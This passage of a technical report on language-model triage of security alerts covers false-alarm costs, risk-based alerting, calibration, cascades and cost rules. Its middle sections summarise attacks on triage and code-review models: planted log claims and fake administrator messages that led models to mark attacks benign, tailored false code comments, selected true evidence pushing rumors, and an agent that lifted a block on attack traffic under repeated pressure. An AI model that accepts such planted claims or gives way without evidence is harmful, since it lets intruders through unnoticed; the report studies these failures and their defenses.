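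An extra false alarm does the most damage just after the queue exceeds what analysts can review. If they can review *C* of *N* escalations, they open a share *C*/*N* of the attack alerts, and one more false alarm lowers that share by about *C*/*N*². When the queue is ten times that size, another false alarm makes little difference because most of the attacks in it already go unread.

### Escalations that arrive with an argument

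All the experiments so far used bare alarms, but an escalation from AIDA could include the retrieved evidence, a case for the verdict and a rival explanation. According to Ndichu and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues organizes the research around automation, augmentation and collaboration. Closing an alert would be automation, and giving an analyst a written case would be augmentation. ALERT-BENCH tests only automation, because no analyst reads the case.

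The best evidence that a written case could help comes from a field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking region six cases from its past alarms, four false and two real. The analysts used their normal tools and had 30 minutes for all six.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right but correctly explained only 22 of those. In one case, a developer's ordinary traffic had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts classified it correctly, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Several complained afterward about missing information. Nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines, but they hadn't found it in the time they had.

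A model that collects those facts could save an analyst several searches, but this only helps if the searches would take longer than reading the model's argument. A 300-word argument takes about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, which is a quarter of a five-minute review but only 2% of an hour-long investigation. A long argument could therefore slow down quick triage and still speed up deeper work. Neither Tsegai and colleagues nor Eilertsen timed analysts reading their systems' output, so whether it saves time in practice is unknown.

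In the study, some analysts' explanations merely repeated the alarm's name or text from the monitoring system. Analysts in a hurry could just as easily repeat a model's argument, and their review would then add little protection against the model's mistakes.

AIDA's results also suggest that analysts would receive the weakest rival explanations with the alerts for which they most need strong ones. Its challenge closed the benign alerts for which the Adversary had a good objection, and the Adversary had objected only weakly to the 12 false escalations that remained. These false escalations may also take longer to review than ordinary false alarms, because the model has already closed the easy ones. A system could reduce the problem by listing the harmless explanations it had not ruled out, even those it rated unlikely.

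### Context, repetition and risk-based alerting

Some researchers doubt that false alarms are the main difficulty. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed SOC staff who did not see false positives as a major problem. The disagreement with Alahmadi and colleagues is probably partly about definitions, since an analyst who counts a benign trigger as a correct alert will report few false positives. Roden, who had worked as a security analyst, suggests in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) that people become comfortable with many false alarms because the alarms teach them what normal activity looks like.

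This is plausible for varied alerts in manageable numbers. It does not help with alerts that nobody has time to open, and an analyst learns nothing new from the five-hundredth harmless mail login. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) attributes the problem to detection rules that are too unspecific. It also repeats the criticism that machine-learning triage is an "end of pipe" solution, which deals with the flood of alerts without reducing it. The same criticism applies to a challenge step. If a third of the alerts come from one rule about mail logins, rewriting that rule could save more work than arguing about each alert it raises.

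Risk-based alerting is a cheaper way to deal with the flood. It scores alerts by what else is happening around them and needs no language model. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be too minor to review, but all three on one machine in one day could mean that an intruder is stealing data. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test of the method. They scored each alert on five signs of risk:

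- many alerts close together on the same machine
- many different kinds of alert close together
- a kind of alert that seldom occurs
- an alert that does not recur on a regular schedule
- a high severity level in the detection rule

They combined the five scores into a weighted average and ranked the alerts by it. They tested the ranking on each of eight data sets, using weights from the other seven. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. The variety of alerts was the most useful single sign.

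In one data set, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. An analyst who read only the top tenth of the ranking would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been ranked by severity. In another data set, 51 of 1,819 alerts came from an attack, and the top tenth included 50 of them, compared with about eight when ranked by severity. An ordinary desktop computer scored 413 alerts per second, or more than 35 million a day.

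Extra false alarms do less harm when escalations are ranked well. In the earlier table, analysts are assumed to open escalations in random order, so every false alarm could push out an attack. If attacks are near the top, extra false alarms near the bottom go unread and don't push out any attacks. With a perfect ranking, an analyst with time for only 50 of AIDA's 127 escalations would open all 9.7 attack alerts, instead of 3.8 in random order.

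However, the method gets its best results by comparing each alert with those in the half hour before and after it, to judge how varied they are. This means waiting half an hour for a score, about as long as the 29-minute average breakout time for 2025. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, so that each score was available immediately, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75, hardly better than severity. Risk-based alerting in this form therefore suits a queue that analysts work through over a shift better than decisions needed within minutes.

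Attack alerts were also much more common in the test data than in most SOCs, making up 1% to 98% of alerts depending on the set. Even in the first example above, about 95% of the alerts in the top tenth were false. At the Illinois center, the top tenth would still contain almost 1,400 alerts a day, more than the 864 its team could review. Uetz and colleagues did not test the ranking with analysts, who might distrust it and keep checking the bottom of the list.

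They recommend comparing language-model triage with risk-based alerting to see whether it justifies its higher cost. The comparison matters because simpler ranking can already work well. Uetz and colleagues also tested Wazuh alerts from the same log collection as ALERT-BENCH's logs, and ranking them by severity alone scored 0.99. When alerts are this easy to separate, a challenge step can do little to improve the order in which analysts read them.

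## Does it catch planted evidence?

Extra scrutiny could be worthwhile if it catches intruders who plant evidence to make an intrusion look harmless. Planted evidence means false or misleading traces that an attacker leaves in logs or files, without any instructions to the model. A model that reads such traces may accept the harmless explanation and close the alert. If it must also test the hostile explanation, it may notice details that don't fit the harmless one.

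No published experiment appears to have given a model both a competing-hypotheses prompt and tampered logs. The closest experiments involve code review, social media and an artificial game. They suggest that arguing for alternative explanations helps little unless the model can also check a record that the attacker could not write to.

### A false maintenance entry

Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password and logs in to a file server at 2 a.m. The intruder stops the backup software, copies a large folder and writes in the server's log that scheduled maintenance has begun. The stopped backup sets off an alert. Real maintenance could leave the same login, stopped backup and log entry, so the log fits both explanations.

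Bayes' rule shows how much the entry is worth:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | attack) / *P*(evidence | maintenance)

Say the chance of an attack was 10% before anyone read the entry. If intruders and real administrators are equally likely to leave such an entry, the fraction equals 1 and the chance stays at 10%.

A challenger that reads only this log can't improve on that figure. If its argument *A* depends only on the records *E*, then *P*(attack | *E*, *A*) = *P*(attack | *E*), however long the argument is. Arguing can't separate two explanations that fit the records equally well, though it can correct a model that misread the records or expose a careless forgery, such as an entry that names a job the server never runs.

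A change calendar could separate real maintenance from intrusions if another team approves the work in advance and server administrators can't edit the calendar. Suppose 95% of real maintenance has a matching approval and 2% of intrusions coincide with one. If 10% of alerts come from attacks, a missing approval raises the chance of an attack to 69%, and a matching one lowers it to 0.2%. If only 0.1% of alerts come from attacks, a missing approval raises the chance to just 2%, because most unapproved work is done by honest staff who skipped the paperwork.

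### Claims and instructions

ALERT-BENCH contains no planted evidence, so Tsegai and colleagues' results do not measure whether a challenger catches it. Canale's cover stories fooled a triage model, but that model had no challenger.

The gap extends beyond alert triage. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) studied models that help examine seized computers and found no existing test of whether planted evidence makes it into a forensic conclusion. They distinguish planted instructions, which the model may follow, from planted claims, which it may treat as true. Many defenses look for instructions, so they don't detect a false claim that contains none.

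Attackers have already begun writing text aimed at AI models. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found in March 2026, that contain text meant to manipulate Cloudflare's detection systems.

The closest experiment on security logs used planted text that mixed claims with instructions. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added text to 120 made-up log entries about attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify them. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked. Fake messages from a security administrator, asking the model to mark the entry as benign, succeeded 68% of the time. Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut this to 15%. Neither setup asked the model to test a rival explanation.

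### A debate over planted claims

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) came closest to testing whether argument exposes a false claim, though it used program code instead of logs. An attacking model wrote functions that contained a real bug, then added comments giving false reasons why the code was safe. The attacker could read each detector's explanation of its verdict and revise the comments for up to five rounds.

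One of the four detectors, VulTrial, resembles a challenge step with a judge. One agent looks for bugs, another defends the code, a moderator summarizes the dispute and a review board decides. VulTrial, using GPT-4o, found 105 of 125 bugs in code without planted comments. It reversed its verdict on all 105 when the planted comments were added.

In 70% of these cases, the agent that was supposed to find the bug believed the comments. In the rest, that agent objected, but the defender treated the comment as fact and argued for the attacker's claim, and the board agreed with the defender. In triage, a challenger that doubts a "malicious" verdict could likewise end up arguing for the attacker's claim, because its job is to argue for a harmless explanation and the planted maintenance entry provides one.

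Wu and Nita-Rotaru then tried several defenses. The table gives the share of correctly detected bugs that the attacker could still hide.

| Defense | VulTrial | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 99% | 94% | 94% | 42% |
| Instruction to judge the code first, then reconsider | 100% | 91% | 93% | 49% |
| Separate first analysis with the comments removed | 96% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

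Telling the systems to be skeptical helped only Vul-RAG, which looks up similar past bugs. A separate analysis that excluded the attacker's text worked much better for two of the other systems, but VulTrial's later debate usually overturned that analysis. The most effective defense was a separate model that deleted any comment it could not check against the code. Fewer than 3% of the attacks got past this filter, but the attacker had no further rounds to adapt to it.

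Filtering has also worked on monitoring data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted data led agents that manage servers to compromise their own systems. A filter blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

A cover story is harder to filter out of a log than out of code, where deleting a false comment leaves the bug in place. Deleting the maintenance entry leaves a login and a stopped backup, which are still ambiguous, and a filter that deleted every such entry would also remove the honest ones.

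Other results suggest that simple planted claims are much less effective. In the same study, a fixed comment stating that the pointer was safe fooled the detectors only 3% to 17% of the time, and it fooled VulTrial most often. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models on 100 code samples with comments such as false claims of a security audit. The comments had no significant overall effect, although *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) notes that they still caused 28 misses.

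The difference probably comes from tailoring. A challenge step therefore helps only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the cover story is good enough to fool the first reading but still contradicts something in the retrieved records. An outside attacker usually can't read a SOC model's reasoning, which makes tailoring harder. But Breitinger and colleagues note that a commercial product may use the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker could practice on another copy.

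### Evidence that is true but selected

A cover story can consist entirely of true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini select and arrange true social media posts to suggest a rumor that none of the posts established. In one example, posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death. The model that read these posts concluded that he was the first person killed.

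Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance in both of the small models that Hu and colleagues tried it on. Further review helped little. A majority vote among five runs still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models, and a judge that read the original posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. A stronger judge than this 14-billion-parameter model might do better, but it would have only the same posts to work from.

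A third defense checked whether any single post directly established the claim. If none did but the posts strongly promoted the claim, the system warned the model, which could also answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test.

The gain looks smaller when compared with a model that accepted nothing, which would have been right 66% of the time because the test had 158 rumors and 80 true claims. The warned models reached 68% to 77% in the version with fictional names, where accuracy was higher. The check also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims in the version with real names. A SOC that used such a check would probably escalate many harmless alerts whose explanation depends on combining several records.

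Selected evidence is a realistic problem for the file server because an intruder could copy the folder during real maintenance, when the calendar entry and the administrator's log messages are all true. Only the link between the approved work and the copying would be false. A useful check therefore has to establish whether the approval covers this account, this server and this action, since approval for a software update alone does not explain a copied folder.

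### Naming the other cause

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, reduced the problem to a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. A reporter announces the result of each press. After four rounds the reports flip, either because the other button now earns the point or because the reporter has begun to lie. Both causes produce exactly the same reports, so playing more rounds doesn't help identify the cause. One verified record of what a single round actually earned is enough to identify it.

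Three large models received that record and were asked whether the reporter was honest. They identified a lying reporter 93% to 100% of the time. Nik Khah then added a line saying that payouts switched about as often as reporters began to lie, which barely changed the answers. When the payouts had switched and the reporter was honest, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points for one model, stayed the same for another and rose by 2.7 points for the third. The models already had the verified record, so the test shows that naming a second cause added little when the evidence was decisive.

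The models often failed to clear an honest reporter. Qwen2.5 72B called the reporter a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed and the record matched the report. In triage, a similar bias would produce false escalations even when an independent record supports the harmless explanation.

Models also relied on sources they recognized as bad. Where the two Qwen models correctly identified a liar, they still followed its reports more than 80% of the time when a separate prompt asked which of two new buttons paid. A triage model might likewise notice that a log is unreliable and still use it to reach its verdict.

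The models date from 2024 and had to answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning. Newer models that reason before answering may do better, and a challenge step that makes the comparison explicit may also help.

### When the planted story is hostile

An attacker can also plant traces that make harmless activity look like an attack. They might do this to get a SOC to disable an employee's account, isolate a working server or waste time investigating the wrong machine. A challenger that looks for an attack behind every closed alert would help the attacker do this.

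Models react strongly to suspicious names. Anand and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini misjudged harmless activity partly because a script was called "invis.vbs". Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence in another harmless case. Anyone who can create a file or a task on a machine can choose names like these. Anand and colleagues also identified four common false positives that would be hard to label confidently from the logs alone.

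A rule that only makes alerts harder to close would not solve this problem. The hostile explanation also needs independent evidence before software contains a machine or account.

### Records the attacker could not write

Whether a record is independent depends on the intruder's access. If the intruder controls the file server but not the other systems, the candidates differ as follows.

| Record | What the intruder can do to it | What it can show |
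|---|---|---|
| The server's own log | Add, edit or delete entries | Little about events after the break-in |
| A protected copy in the central log store | Send new false entries, but not edit old ones | Whether someone later changed the server's log |
| The firewall's log | Create traffic, but not edit the record of it | Whether the server sent a large amount of data outside |
| The change calendar | Nothing | Whether another team approved this work |

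*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events a client sends with those that arrive, since a mismatch may reveal tampering. The comparison would miss the maintenance entry if the intruder wrote it before the server sent its log, because the sent and received copies would both contain it.

Even a protected log can contain an attacker's words. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud providers record file names and browser descriptions exactly as visitors write them. The record is good evidence that a request arrived, but the text inside it is not good evidence of why. Separate models that read the same tampered log are not independent sources, and neither were the five runs in the rumor experiment.

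Breitinger and colleagues showed the value of a better source in a small test. They put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk with a note that called the animals triceratopses and told the model to disregard the rhinoceros label. A small model that could read the note but not see the photographs reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures. When it could see the photographs, it reported that the note contradicted them. This worked for one of the two models they tried.

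Pandey and Bhujang recommend a similar condition for security logs: a model should advise inaction only when it has explicit supporting evidence that software can check. A challenge step could help by identifying which record would distinguish between the explanations. In AIDA, the Judge would then have to order another round of searches, and the system would need access to the calendar.

When the record needed to check a claim is missing, argument alone can lead an agent to a bad decision. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which agents had correctly blocked a known database attack. Someone then blamed the block for failed customer payments, but the log needed to check this was missing. An agent using a Qwen model kept the block in place. Another, using Hy3, first asked for the log but gave in under repeated pressure and let the attack traffic through without any new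 evidence. In triage, the safer response to a missing record is to escalate the alert with a note on what to check, which adds to the analysts' queue.

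## Can the same scrutiny be had for less?

AIDA uses about 34,000 tokens per alert. A SOC can lower the cost, sometimes by a lot, by training one model to weigh the evidence in a few hundred tokens, running the full procedure on a cheaper model, or giving every alert a quick first verdict and saving the full procedure for the doubtful ones. The main risk in each case is that the cheaper system closes an attack with high confidence, because nothing then prompts a second look.

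### Training a model to reason briefly

At CrowdStrike, Khanna and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, on 388,336 detections that human analysts had labeled. Each detection is a record from software that monitors a Windows computer. It lists the program that ran, the programs that started it, how common the file is and how severe the behavior looked. The model reads the record, writes out its reasoning and labels the detection malicious or benign, without making any searches.

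The first training stage was an automated search for the best prompt. The most accurate prompt scored 87.5%, but it relied on numeric cutoffs, such as calling a detection benign when its prevalence value was 70 or more. Khanna and colleagues considered such rules brittle and unhelpful to analysts, so they had a second model penalize prompts that used them. The prompt they kept scored 72.0%, compared with 62.0% for their handwritten one.

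In the second stage, self-training, the model learned from its own answers that had reached the right label. For detections the model got wrong, the untrained model was given the right label and wrote an argument for it. A judge model then discarded arguments that revealed the label had been supplied. After 25 rounds, accuracy was 81.7%.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label in the right format and 0 for anything else. Accuracy on a validation sample rose to 87.7%. The average answer shrank from 426 tokens to under 300 over the first 5,000 of 8,000 steps, then leveled off.

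That final accuracy is almost the same as the 87.5% that the cutoff prompt reached without any training. Written reasoning therefore did little to improve label accuracy on validation data, although the cutoffs might have failed sooner on new data. Its clearer benefit is that it gives analysts an argument they can check.

The training doesn't require a rival explanation, but the model comes close to giving one in the paper's example. The alert is for process injection, a way of running malicious code inside another program. The model explains the event as Windows starting PowerPoint normally, and the system closes the alert with a confidence of 0.99.

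### Why reasoning spoils the confidence score

A SOC that closes alerts automatically needs to know which verdicts it can trust. With a model that outputs only a label, it can use the probability the model gives to that label. This stops working when the model reasons first. If *r* is the reasoning the model writes, then

*P*(label | record) = sum over all possible *r* of *P*(*r* | record) × *P*(label | record, *r*)

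Once the model has written "so this is likely benign", the last factor is close to 1, whether or not the detection is benign. The model's doubt is now in the other factor, which measures how often it would have argued for the opposite label and can't be determined from a single answer.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made answers more accurate, but it made the probabilities the models assigned to those answers worse at separating right from wrong. Generating ten answers and counting how many agreed remained a reliable way to do this. In triage, that would mean running each investigation ten times to judge how far to trust its conclusion.

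Asking the model how sure it is costs less, but the model may overstate its confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are generally overconfident, and more so when they reason longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that small models' confidence rose faster than their accuracy on problems designed to mislead them. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence afterward estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right. A SOC could use the first estimate to decide whether an alert needs a longer investigation and the second to decide whether to close it.

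This is why Khanna and colleagues needed a separate model, called a calibrator, to estimate whether a verdict is right. They trained a second copy of the 30-billion-parameter model on four answers to each training detection, each marked correct or incorrect. Like AIDA's Judge, the calibrator assesses a finished argument, but it can't order another search.

The calibrator needed training. An untrained model's confidence stayed close to 0.73 for nearly every detection, so no cutoff could separate the reliable verdicts from the rest, and the system closed nothing at the strictest setting. The system closed 39.2% of benign detections in the test week when only the calibrator was trained, and 64.8% when the classifier was trained too.

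### The drop in precision on later data

Analysts told Khanna and colleagues that they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were benign. The team set the confidence cutoffs on the validation data, aiming for 98% correct closures in the strict setting and 95% in the medium setting, and applied them unchanged to the test week. The table compares the system with a model the team trained to output only a label.

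| Model and setting | Validation: closures that were correct | Validation: benign detections closed | Test: closures that were correct | Test: benign detections closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, strict | 98.9% | 7.2% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Label only, medium | 95.7% | 85.1% | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning and calibrator, strict | 98.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning and calibrator, medium | 95.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

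In the main result, the share of benign detections closed at the strict setting rose from 21.8% to 64.8%. CrowdStrike's blog post *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents this as a gain at the same 98% precision and leaves out the 90.8%. CrowdStrike employs the paper's authors and sells Charlotte AI, the assistant they trained the classifier for.

In the test week, the label-only model was wrong in 1.7% of its closures and the reasoning system in 9.2%. The label-only model's medium setting is a fairer comparison because its precision (89.2%) was close to the reasoning system's, and it closed more benign detections (75.6%). The test data therefore show little sign that reasoning allowed more automatic closing at equal precision. It did on the validation data, where the reasoning system closed 80.0% of benign detections at about 98% precision and the label-only model closed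 7.2%.

The drop means that 92 of every 1,000 automatically closed alerts are real threats, compared with the 20 the analysts had agreed to accept. Within weeks, the strictest setting had fallen to about 90% precision, the level the analysts had defined as low confidence, their loosest setting.

The share of correct closures also depends on how common attacks are. The scores that Khanna and colleagues report for untrained models on 1,000 of the test detections imply that about 61% of that sample was malicious. If the rest of the test week was similar, the system wrongly closed about 4% of all real threats. In a queue where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, the same error rates would make more than 99.99% of closures correct, but the system would still wrongly close about 4% of the attacks.

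Khanna and colleagues recommend monitoring the system and recalibrating it regularly. A random sample of 100 closures would contain about two mistakes at the validation rate and nine at the test rate, a large enough difference to notice. They estimate an hour per detection, so checking the sample would take 100 hours.

### New attack types and shorter training examples

All of Khanna and colleagues' data came from one SOC, and they did not hold out any attack types from training. Canale held out attack types from training in the simulated company. A four-billion-parameter model trained on labeled examples wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen. Reinforcement learning raised that rate in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%.

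The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a benign alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a benign alert there. If *p* is the chance that the alert is an attack, closing it pays better when

(1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5 × *p*

which is true whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model trained this way should close an alert that it considers 35% likely to be an attack. Canale regards this as a hypothesis, and a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. A second pass of ordinary supervised training worked much better, cutting wrongful closures of unseen types from 36% to 13%.

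Training a model on shorter examples can also shorten its reasoning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, had a model write 10 to 15 steps of reasoning for each training alert. They measured how strongly each step affected the probability of the right label and kept the three to five steps with the most effect per token. They report accuracy 4.1 points higher than with full-length reasoning.

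The size of the saving is unclear, because the paper gives it as a 68% reduction in tokens, as using 68% of the tokens, and as a 29% saving. The selection rule could also remove the reasoning that matters most for a challenge. If a model considers a rival explanation and rejects it, that step may have little effect on the label and so be among the first removed.

### Running the same steps on a cheaper model

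Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five open-weight models, which differed in the attacks they caught as well as in their false escalations. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 300 alerts.

| Model | Attack alerts escalated (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 54 | 31 | 0.777 |
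| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 | 0.098 |

Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's totals, and the two models disagreed on only two alerts. Qwen is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a SOC could use AIDA's full procedure without paying per token or sending its logs to another company.

The other results show that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality here. GPT-OSS is 13 times as large as Qwen but missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as Qwen and did worse than chance, since attacks made up 18% of all alerts but only 10% of those it escalated. Escalating every alert would have given an F1 of 0.305.

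The models also failed differently under the same instructions. Gemma4 escalated too often and GPT-OSS too rarely. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of eight models that examine decompiled programs for malware, likewise concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a triage policy. A SOC that switches to a cheaper model should therefore expect a different mix of errors, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

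Qwen's result needs confirming on other data. The model caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 97% for its recall, and ALERT-BENCH's attacks are unusually easy to recognize.

Running a small model locally can also cost more than calling a large hosted one. In Canale's simulation, two days of calls to Gemini 4 cost about $2, while reserving a graphics processor for a local model cost about $190. At those prices, the local model becomes cheaper at roughly 7,700 calls a day, and a cheaper hosted model would raise that number.

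### A quick verdict first

A cascade gives every alert a cheap first verdict and runs the costly step only when confidence in that verdict is low. The expected cost per alert is

*C* = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first verdict, *c*₂ the cost of the full investigation and *q* the share of alerts that go on to it. Take Direct-Prompt, at $0.016 per alert, as the first step and AIDA, at $0.109, as the second. If 20% of alerts go on to AIDA, the average cost is $0.016 + 0.2 × $0.109, or about $0.038. For 10,000 alerts a day, that comes to $378, compared with $1,090 for running AIDA on all of them. The cascade is cheaper as long as fewer than 85% of alerts need the second step.

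The cascade's accuracy depends on the share of the first step's mistakes that reach the second. On ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA caught 86 of the 91 that Direct-Prompt wrongly closed. If a share *g* of those wrong closures goes on to AIDA, and AIDA judges them as it did before, the cascade catches 134 + 86 × *g* attack alerts. Sending on a random fifth of all alerts would raise the total to only about 151. To catch 90% of the attack alerts, the confidence score would have to flag about 80% of the wrong closures while sending on only a fifth of all alerts. Tsegai and colleagues did not test a cascade, so nobody knows whether Direct-Prompt's confidence is that informative.

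If only low-confidence verdicts get a second look, a confidently wrong one goes unchallenged. AIDA's Strategist wrongly called the mail-login alert an attack with a confidence of 0.95, so a rule that challenged only verdicts below 0.9 would have let the mistake stand. Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example contained that number. A cutoff would send either all of their verdicts for a second look or none.

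The right cutoff also depends on the cost of each error. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule from decision theory, which is to escalate when the chance of an attack is at least

*t* = cost of a false escalation / (cost of a false escalation + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false escalation, *t* is 9.1%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, *t* is 0.1%, and the system has to distinguish a 99.95% chance that an alert is harmless from a 99.8% chance. No confidence score described above has been shown to be that precise. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule only in simulation, with two conventional classifiers.

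### How cascades handle unfamiliar attacks

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested the first step of such a system on web requests, which are simpler to triage than alerts. They inserted known attack strings into real browsing traffic and left one family of attacks at a time out of the data used to train and adjust the first step. It could send at most about 5% of harmless requests to the slower second step.

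One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside a website's own folders. ModernBERT, a small language model trained on labeled requests, sent 99.8% of these attacks to the second step when its training data included others of the same kind, but only 55.4% of the same attacks when it didn't. Across ten training runs, it rated between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks. Some of these still reached the second step because the cutoff for sending a request on was also below 5%.

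Jev, a commercial model that returns quick yes-or-no answers with probabilities, did far better without any training on this traffic, forwarding at least 97.6% of each attack family. These public attacks may have been in its training data, which its maker does not disclose, but it also forwarded all nine exploits published after its release.

Putting an even cheaper filter in front of Jev brought the problem back. Kisielewicz and colleagues used the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of detection rules, to pass the most suspicious fifth of traffic to Jev. That combination sent on 73% of 423 exploits from 2025 and 2026, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on login bypass attempts, sending on 29%. Most of those requests matched no rule, so Jev never received them.

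A cheaper first step may not save much money. Jev costs about $26 per million requests. If AIDA examined 5% of those million requests at its GPT-4.1 cost, the second step would cost about $5,450, more than 200 times as much. Nearly all the savings have to come from sending fewer requests to the second step. When the limit on harmless requests sent on was 0.1% instead of 5%, Jev still sent on 82% to 97% of each unfamiliar attack family, but ModernBERT sent on only 6% of the path traversal attacks.

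Welch and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement might be a better trigger than confidence. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a version of this by asking Jev and similar models the same question in four ways and sending on requests that got conflicting answers or a high attack score. With the same limit on harmless requests sent on, this caught fewer unfamiliar attacks than the score alone. Generating ten separate lines of reasoning takes more computation, but it could still work because it differs from rewording a question.

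### Learning when to ask a person

Learning to defer replaces the fixed cutoff with a second model trained to decide which verdicts to pass to a person. In principle, the second model can learn that the first is often wrong about a certain kind of alert even when the first model's confidence is high.

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps learning from analysts. One model gives each alert a priority. A second model either accepts that priority or defers the alert to an analyst, then learns from the analyst's correction. On one public data set, the system deferred 37% fewer alerts than the comparison methods and was 13% to 16% more accurate on critical alerts. It used conventional machine-learning models on network records, so the results may not apply to language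 models that investigate alerts.

A conventional model can do the first step of triage with little compute. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes one that learned from analysts' past decisions. Over six months in a working SOC, it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

A system that learns to defer gets corrections only on the alerts it sends to analysts. If it confidently accepts a wrong verdict, no correction follows, and it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. Sending a random 1% of closed alerts through the full investigation would provide some of the missing feedback for about a tenth of a cent per alert. But in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, Direct-Prompt closes about four attack alerts daily, so a 1% sample would include one only about every 25 days.

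## Where in the pipeline is it worth paying for?

Asking a model to argue for alternative explanations wastes money when it can't improve the verdict, even if the step is cheap. A SOC can run the step on every alert, only before it escalates, closes or contains something, or on a sample of alerts it has already closed. The same number of tokens brings very different benefits at each of these points.

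### A rule for each verdict

Challenging a proposed verdict pays when

*r* × *R* − *k* × *K* > *c* + *d*

Here *r* is the chance that the challenge corrects a wrong verdict, and *R* is the loss this avoids. The chance that it changes a right verdict to a wrong one is *k*, and *K* is the resulting loss. The price of the tokens is *c*, and *d* is the expected loss from waiting for the answer.

Before an escalation, *R* is the cost of a needless review and *K* is the cost of a missed attack. Before a closure, *R* is the cost of a missed attack and *K* is the cost of a needless review. When the queue is crowded, the cost of a needless review includes the cost of any real attack it displaces from the queue.

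The chance that a challenge will correct a verdict depends on how many of the proposed verdicts are wrong and how many of those the challenge fixes. That chance is low where verdicts are already good or where the challenger lacks the evidence to detect the mistake. The delay matters little when an alert will sit in an analyst's queue anyway, but it can matter a lot when software is about to stop an intruder.

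On ALERT-BENCH, self-review would not be worth using even if tokens were free. After either kind of review, GPT-4.1 caught fewer attacks and escalated more benign alerts, so the left side of the rule is negative whatever cost a SOC assigns to each error.

### Tokens against analyst time

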